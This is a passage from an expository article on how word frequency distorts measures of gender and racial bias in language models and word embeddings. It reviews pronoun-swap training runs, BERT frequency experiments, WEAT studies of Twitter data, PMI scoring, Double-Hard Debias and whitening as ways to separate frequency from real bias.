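| 1 billion | Male | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap shrank in all four cases. The smaller model had more bias, and its bias fell further. The result for the larger model is less precise because it depends on only 18 pairs of sentences, so one different answer changes the gap by 5.6 percentage points.

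Because the biased pairs were selected in advance, a single run could not show whether changing the text had narrowed the gap. The gap on these pairs is 100 percentage points at the original checkpoint by definition. If the model only slightly favored the biased answer on some of them, any small disturbance could flip its answer and narrow the gap, even without a change to the text.

Nadkarni and colleagues did find such disturbances. When they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, the results differed. They attribute this to unavoidable noise from spreading the work across many GPUs. They therefore trained three times on each version of the text, including the original, and compared the averages. The undersampling test lacks this kind of repetition. Three runs are still few, but because the comparison includes models retrained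 on the original text, the selection of pairs can't explain the whole fall in bias.

Some bias remained after the swap. One likely reason is that the models had already trained on much unaltered text. The repeated steps make up only about 8% of the smaller model's training up to that point, and 7% of the larger one's. Documents that mention none of the professions may also have contributed, for example if "she" often appears in them with other words that are common near "nurse".

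The way a model learns could account for some of the remainder. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same text but for different tasks. Models trained to fill in hidden words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than models trained to predict the next word, though both kinds still had a strong male bias. In speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that models did not closely follow the gender most common for each term in their training data. In both cases, word counts in the training text were not enough to predict how the models behaved.

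The OLMo 2 result is also limited because the intervention took place early in training, and some frequency effects may appear only later. Biderman and colleagues found that in the larger Pythia models, accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions did not begin to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text until about 45% of the way through training.

### Why swapping pronouns doesn't repeat the undersampling test

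Suppose a batch of text contains 90,000 mentions of "he" and 30,000 of "she". "Engineer" appears near 900 of the "he"s and 100 of the "she"s, or 1% and 0.33%. Randomly removing half of the "he"s would leave both percentages the same on average. Suppose instead that a program changes every "he" to "she" in the documents about engineers, which contain 5,000 "he"s, including the 900 near "engineer". The totals become 85,000 and 35,000, and "engineer" now appears near 2.9% of the "she"s and none of the "he"s. The swap changes the totals slightly, but it reverses the association that the experiment is about.

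A drop in bias after a swap could therefore come from either change, so the result from Nadkarni and colleagues neither supports nor contradicts the undersampling result. This isn't a flaw in their study, because their hypothesis was about pronouns and professions appearing together.

Their bias measure makes a pure frequency effect less likely than in the Pythia experiment. The pronoun is already in the sentence and the model chooses between two professions, so a general increase in the probability of "she" favors neither answer. In the Pythia experiment, the model chooses between pronouns, so such an increase affects the answer directly.

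As a further control, researchers could swap a different 5,000 "he"s, in documents that mention none of the professions. In the example, the totals would again be 85,000 and 35,000, but about 1.1% of the "he"s and 0.3% of the "she"s would still have "engineer" nearby. If the bias fell as much as in the original experiment, the pronoun totals would be the more likely cause. If it barely changed, the contexts in which the professions appear would be more likely.

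Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing many documents changes token frequencies and the mix of subjects, the same confounds that affect undersampling. They recommend smaller edits for more precise questions, although such edits may be too weak to have an effect. But a small edit can still change token frequencies more than a larger one does. The researchers measured how much each intervention changed the distribution of tokens, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Swapping male pronouns in the smaller model's text changed 0.6% of tokens and gave a value of 0.021. In one of their experiments on factual knowledge, replacing whole documents changed 8.5% of tokens but gave a value of only 0.017. The pronoun swap changed the distribution more because all its changes fell on a few very common words.

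### Changing only how often a word occurs

The best template for an undersampling test on language models is a study of grammar. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested whether BERT chooses the right verb form, such as "adds" rather than "add" after a singular subject. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, their initial version of BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

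This was only a correlation, so they trained new versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them, and then put back enough to give each verb form a set number of occurrences. In one experiment, the singular and plural forms were equally common, and errors became steadily rarer as the count of each form rose from 1 to 10,000 across nine models.

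Another experiment kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other between 1 and 10,000. It varied the singular for half of the verbs and the plural for the other half, so that a general preference for singular or plural verbs could not explain the result. When the competing form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose count had stayed the same. Corpus size is an unlikely cause, because it varied by less than 1% across the experiments.

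They also trained a classifier to tell from a verb's vector whether the verb was singular or plural. Its accuracy on a given form did not depend on how common the competing form was. So BERT's vectors contained the information it needed, but it often predicted the more common form anyway.

This is the clearest evidence that the relative frequency of two words can distort a language model's predictions. The subject of the sentence determines the correct form, so how common the words are doesn't justify the errors. Gender bias may not behave the same way, but the design would suit a study of it well.

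### What a gender version would need

Such a study no longer needs much compute. Trhlik and colleagues used small BERT-like models that learn from about 100 million words, and each training run took about 30 GPU-hours. To check that these models are a fair substitute for BERT, they applied the same bias-reduction methods to both. The resulting changes in bias and performance in the small models had a correlation of 0.98 with those in BERT.

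They then applied counterfactual data augmentation to the training text, adding gender-swapped copies of sentences that made it 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. But male words had made up 2.07% of the original corpus and female words 1.03%, and the swapped copies removed this imbalance as well as balancing the contexts.

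A third corpus would help to separate these changes. To build it, researchers would duplicate random sentences that contain female words but no male ones until the two genders were mentioned equally often. If this reduced bias as much as the swapped copies did, the imbalance in mentions would be a sufficient explanation. Trhlik and colleagues also studied the influence of gender imbalance on bias. Their results are relevant to the undersampling test to the extent that the number of mentions changed and the contexts did not. *Is She Even Relevant?* also trained a BERT model from scratch, on 26 million words from Dutch books, but deliberately kept the natural gender imbalance.

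The verb design would have to change for pronouns, because removing every sentence with "he" would take out up to 15% of Wikipedia, far more than Wei and colleagues removed for their verbs. Researchers could instead keep all the sentences and replace a random share of the "he"s with an invented pronoun, as in the pseudoword experiments. Training the small models three times at each of five shares would take about 450 GPU-hours, less than one run of the original BERT.

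Some test sentences should have a correct pronoun, such as "My father said that he was tired." If "he" became rare in the training corpus and the model gave "she" a higher probability even in these sentences, that could not be a reasonable guess about someone whose gender is unknown. For sentences about nurses and engineers, it would be better to give the model the pronoun and have it predict the profession, so that a change in the overall probability of "he" would not count as a change in bias.

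## How can a study of bias guard against the frequency effect?

The frequency effect nearly led researchers to a false conclusion in a study of racial bias on Twitter, where the words of unequal frequency were first names rather than pronouns. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a WEAT score calculated from an area's tweets reflects racial attitudes there. They had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, but many areas had too few to train a good embedding from scratch. They therefore trained a CBOW embedding on about a million tweets drawn evenly from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times and averaged the scores.

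Their WEAT compared typically white and typically Black first names by their similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means more anti-Black associations. They compared the scores with five local measures: a reaction-time test of implicit bias, people's reports of how warmly they felt towards each group (explicit bias), two survey measures of white residents' attitudes, and residential segregation. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure changes when the WEAT score rises by one standard deviation.

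| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Demographics | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five associations were statistically significant without controls, and they remained significant after controls for poverty, education, population, region and similar factors. None remained significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones. Without that frequency control, a researcher could easily have reported that tweets reveal local prejudice.

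Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings place common words near common words and rare words near rare words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in tweets, so they are closer to the unpleasant words. The WEAT score then mostly measures how rare the names are. This would also explain why three of the associations have the wrong sign, because a measure of how few Black people live in an area could be lower where racial resentment is higher, while a measure of hostility should not be.

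Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the table supports. The coefficient for implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but the one for segregation was −0.12 with all three sets of controls. With only 214 areas, a coefficient of that size can be statistically insignificant even if the true association isn't zero.

### Gender words of equal frequency

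Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing gender words so that the two sides have similar average frequencies. Frequency should then no longer favour either side, but they did not test this on real text.

A study can choose male and female words that occur about equally often, but in Wikipedia this means leaving out the most common ones. The eight male words in Valentini and colleagues' longer list occur about three times as often on average as the eight female ones. If we keep only "girl", "sister" and "female" and "boy", "brother" and "male", the averages are about 201,000 and 198,000, but these six words account for less than 4% of the full list's occurrences. A study that used only them would ignore nearly all the text that refers to people by pronoun, and would give more weight to childhood, family and perhaps biology, where "male" and "female" often refer to animals.

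Words can also be poorly matched even when their average frequencies are close. "Her" and "hers" average 1.86 million occurrences, close to the 1.81 million of "him", but "her" is twice as common as "him" and "hers" is over 300 times rarer. Since each word has the same weight in the bias score, it is safer to match words one by one, or at least to average the logarithms of their frequencies. A study that compares several corpora, such as newspapers from different decades, would need words whose frequencies match in all of them.

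### Copying sentences until the counts match

The group also suggests duplicating randomly chosen documents before training until the words on both sides of the comparison are equally common. This lets researchers keep the pronouns. To make "she" as common as "he" in the 2021 Wikipedia, each sentence with "she" would need about 2.5 extra copies on average. "She" already occurs 3.5 million times, so its contexts should be varied enough.

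With long word lists, no single number of sentence copies can equalize the word counts in every pair. "He" is 3.4 times as common as "she" and "man" is 1.9 times as common as "woman", but "female" is 1.6 times as common as "male". Copying a sentence also raises the counts of the other words in it. Copying sentences with "she" would probably put "girl" even further ahead of "boy". When Valentini and colleagues duplicated sentences with "poor" until the word reached 1 million occurrences, "rich" became about 26% more common.

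Rare words are the hardest to balance. "Hers" would need almost 1,700 copies of each of its sentences to match "his", and the copies would total 12% of the size of the original corpus. Copying would also exaggerate chance co-occurrences. GloVe gives a weight of about 0.03 to a pair of words that co-occurs once, because a single co-occurrence is weak evidence. After 1,700 copies, the same pair would have the full weight of 1, as if it had appeared in 1,700 different sentences. It would be better to drop "hers" from the list.

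### Using PMI instead of an embedding

A PMI-based score avoids the frequency effect because the frequencies of the gender words cancel out. In the original Wikipedia, no frequency group leaned strongly towards either gender on average, although all of them leaned slightly male, as they did in shuffled text. Long lists of gender words also do little harm, because PMI pools the occurrences of all the words for each gender. "Hers" makes up only 0.07% of the female total, so it has almost no influence on the score, whereas it has one eighth of the weight in an average of cosines.

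The drawback is that scores for rare words are noisy. More than half of the words in the Wikipedia vocabulary occur between 100 and about 316 times. A neutral word with 200 occurrences would appear near "she" about 8 times and near "he" about 28 times. The standard error of its score would be about 0.40, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.78 in each direction. A word this rare would need to be more than twice as likely near one pronoun as near the other before we could detect a bias. For a word with 20,000 occurrences, a difference of about 8% would be enough.

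Embeddings are noisy too, but a cosine doesn't come with a confidence interval. The PMI interval is still somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent. Ten uses of "soprano" near "she" in one long biography of a singer are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Resampling whole articles would give a more accurate interval, and this takes much less computation with counts than with embeddings, which would have to be retrained for each sample.

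PMI also misses second-order association, such as the link between "she" and a word that often appears near "actress" and "mother" but rarely near "she" itself. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding related terms to the gender words, but that helps only with connections researchers think of in advance. Researchers could instead calculate cosines between uncompressed vectors of PMI values, which capture shared neighbours. But when Dubossarsky and his coauthors tested such vectors on random samples from a single year, they still found some false dependence on frequency, though far less than with compressed vectors.

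PMI seems the better default for most corpus studies, at least for reasonably common words. An embedding score is a useful supplement when shared neighbours matter. If common words lean towards the more common gender in the embedding but not in the PMI scores, frequency is a likely cause.

### Removing a direction from the vectors

Researchers who want to keep their embeddings can try to remove frequency from the finished vectors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, did this to improve Hard Debias, the bias-removal method from Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 paper. Hard Debias takes the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "boy" and "girl", and finds the main direction that these differences share. If b is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the method replaces the vector w of each gender-neutral word with

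w − (w · b) b

so that the word no longer leans either way along b. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the difference vectors, in which case b would not be a pure gender direction.

They tested this with an early experiment related to the undersampling test. They trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then duplicated the sentences that contain "boy" and trained it again. The length of the boy–girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. The angles between the boy–girl vector and the other difference vectors also changed more than the angles among the others. Duplicating the sentences that contain "daughter" gave a similar result.

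Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison, so we don't know how much these vectors differ between two trainings on the same text. The 1.8% is a rough guide, since nobody had deliberately changed "man" or "woman". The second experiment makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. Cosines don't depend on vector length, so the change in angles is more relevant to bias scores. That change supports the idea that frequency can shift the direction researchers take to be gender.

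The method built on this result has four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each vector.
2. Find the main directions of variation among the vectors (the principal components), which earlier research had linked to word frequency.
3. Remove one of these directions at a time from the 500 most male and 500 most female words, apply Hard Debias, and let a clustering program sort the words into two groups. Choose the direction whose removal makes the groups match the genders least well.
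4. Remove the chosen direction from the whole vocabulary and apply Hard Debias.

For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the chosen direction was the second principal component. For word2vec vectors trained on Google News, it was the eighth. The GloVe results were:

| Test | Original | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (50% is chance) | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
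| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| WEAT effect size, maths and arts | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT effect size, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| WinoBias gap, first sentence type | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| WinoBias gap, second sentence type | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The WinoBias gap measures a program that uses the vectors to resolve pronouns. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the program's performance on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The gap shrank considerably, and performance on ordinary text hardly changed (66.5 before and 66.4 after). But a version of Hard Debias that also treats gendered words reduced the gaps to 10.4 and 3.6, so the extra step may contribute less than it appears to from the table. The method also picks the direction that gives the best clustering result, which partly explains why its clustering result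 is better.

The WEAT rows are the most relevant for measuring bias, and the extra step barely changed them. With word2vec, it lowered the three effect sizes a little further, for example from 0.83 to 0.68 for science and arts. Even a large drop would not have shown that the scores were more accurate, because Hard Debias is supposed to lower them whether or not the bias is real. A study of a corpus would use only the first part of the method, without Hard Debias, and Wang and colleagues give no WEAT results for that.

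The method also may not remove frequency at all, because the selection step never checks how strongly a direction correlates with word counts. The eighth component of the word2vec vectors might represent frequency, but it might equally represent a topic that divides men's text from women's, such as sport. Removing it would then erase some of the real bias a study is trying to measure. Researchers could correlate each direction with word frequency before removing it. A better test would be to remove the direction from embeddings of the undersampled corpora and see whether the bias scores stop changing.

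### Whitening

Whitening adjusts all directions at once instead of deleting one. It centres the vectors on their average, then stretches or shrinks them so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, August 2026) proposed whitening as a routine step before WEAT, out of concern that vectors crowd into one part of the space and make unrelated words look similar. In GPT-2, two random vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 before whitening and 0.001 afterwards. The problem was milder in the static embeddings, with averages of 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec.

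Ono and colleagues ran ten standard WEAT tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 48 did not change in significance, 12 stopped being significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 that lost significance were tests of Black and white names. In GloVe, for instance, the effect size in one of these tests fell from 0.95 to 0.24. One would expect this if rare Black names had inflated the scores, as van Loon and colleagues suspected in their work on Twitter data. But Ono and colleagues leave the cause open, and none of their three experiments varies word frequency.

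The whitened score is not always clearly the better one. In GloVe, whitening brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity, and the rank correlation on one benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.59. In word2vec, agreement with human judgements fell slightly on two of three benchmarks, yet two gender tests, on maths and science, stopped being significant. Ono and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting scores from both before and after whitening.

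There is some evidence that whitening reduces the frequency effect specifically. In *白色化が単語埋め込みに及ぼす効果の検証*, a Japanese paper on the effects of whitening, Sasaki, Heinzerling and colleagues concluded from experiments that whitening removes frequency bias from static embeddings but has effects beyond that on language models' vectors.

A calculation suggests why whitening may not fully remove the frequency effect. Suppose 5% of the vocabulary is common, and one entry of each vector is 1 for common words and 0 for the rest. That entry has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so whitening turns it into about +4.4 for common words and −0.2 for rare ones. In vectors with 300 entries, this alone would give any two common words a cosine of about 0.06.

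The result depends on counting every word in the vocabulary equally, as Ono and colleagues did for static embeddings. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake, because "the" is about a million times as common as a word like "isotropy". They weight each word by its frequency when calculating the average and covariance. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, GloVe scored 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with ordinary whitening and 66.9 with the weighted version.

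That improvement is large, but it is in sentence similarity, which is different from bias. If common words make up 90% of the running text in the example, weighted whitening turns the entry into about +0.3 for common words and −3 for rare ones. Rare words would still resemble each other, but common words no longer would to any great extent. This might suit a study that scores everyday words against "he" and "she", but it could be a poor choice for one that compares rare names.

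### Adjusting for frequency afterwards

The easiest safeguard is to leave the vectors unchanged and account for frequency in the statistical analysis. Guilbeault and Desikan used regression to do this in their November 2026 study of the link between masculine and abstract words in 12 language models. They also split the words into five groups by frequency. From the rarest group to the most common, the average correlations between masculinity and concreteness were −0.127, −0.096, −0.071, −0.065 and −0.089.

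Their adjustment even strengthened the link in some static embeddings, from −0.076 to −0.137 in GloVe and from −0.115 to −0.158 in word2vec. This fits the undersampling results. Concrete words are slightly more common than abstract ones, and common words tend to lean male in these embeddings, so frequency would have hidden part of the link. In BERT, however, the link shrank from −0.113 to −0.033. The average for single words barely moved, which hid these large changes in opposite directions. For phrases, the average link across the 12 models shrank from −0.252 to −0.146.

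Adjusting for word frequency with a regression has weaknesses. Guilbeault and Desikan took their word frequencies from film and television subtitles, which can differ a lot from the text that a model learned from. If the counts are wrong, some of the frequency effect stays in the results. A regression also assumes a particular shape for the effect, usually a straight line, although splitting the words into groups avoids most of that problem. No regression within a single embedding can estimate what would happen if "he" and "she" were equally common.

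The more basic weakness is that adjustment can't separate frequency from anything that varies with it. Suppose that people in areas with few Black residents do write about Black people with more hostility. Black names would then be rarest where the tweets were most hostile. Controlling for name frequency would remove the hostility along with any artefact, so the coefficients could shrink towards zero even if the WEAT score had been right. We would expect the shrinking coefficients in the Twitter study under either explanation, and only the wrong signs favour the artefact.

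Changing how tweets are sampled could help show whether WEAT scores track implicit bias because of the tweets' content or because of how often names appear. Van Loon and colleagues drew 500,000 tweets for each area. They could have chosen these so that Black and white names appeared equally often everywhere, picking at random among the tweets that mention each name. Hostile areas would still have hostile tweets, but their Black names would no longer be rarer. If the WEAT scores still tracked implicit bias, the content of the tweets would be the likely reason. If the association disappeared, name frequency would be the likely cause, provided that enough tweets mentioned each name for the scores to be reliable.
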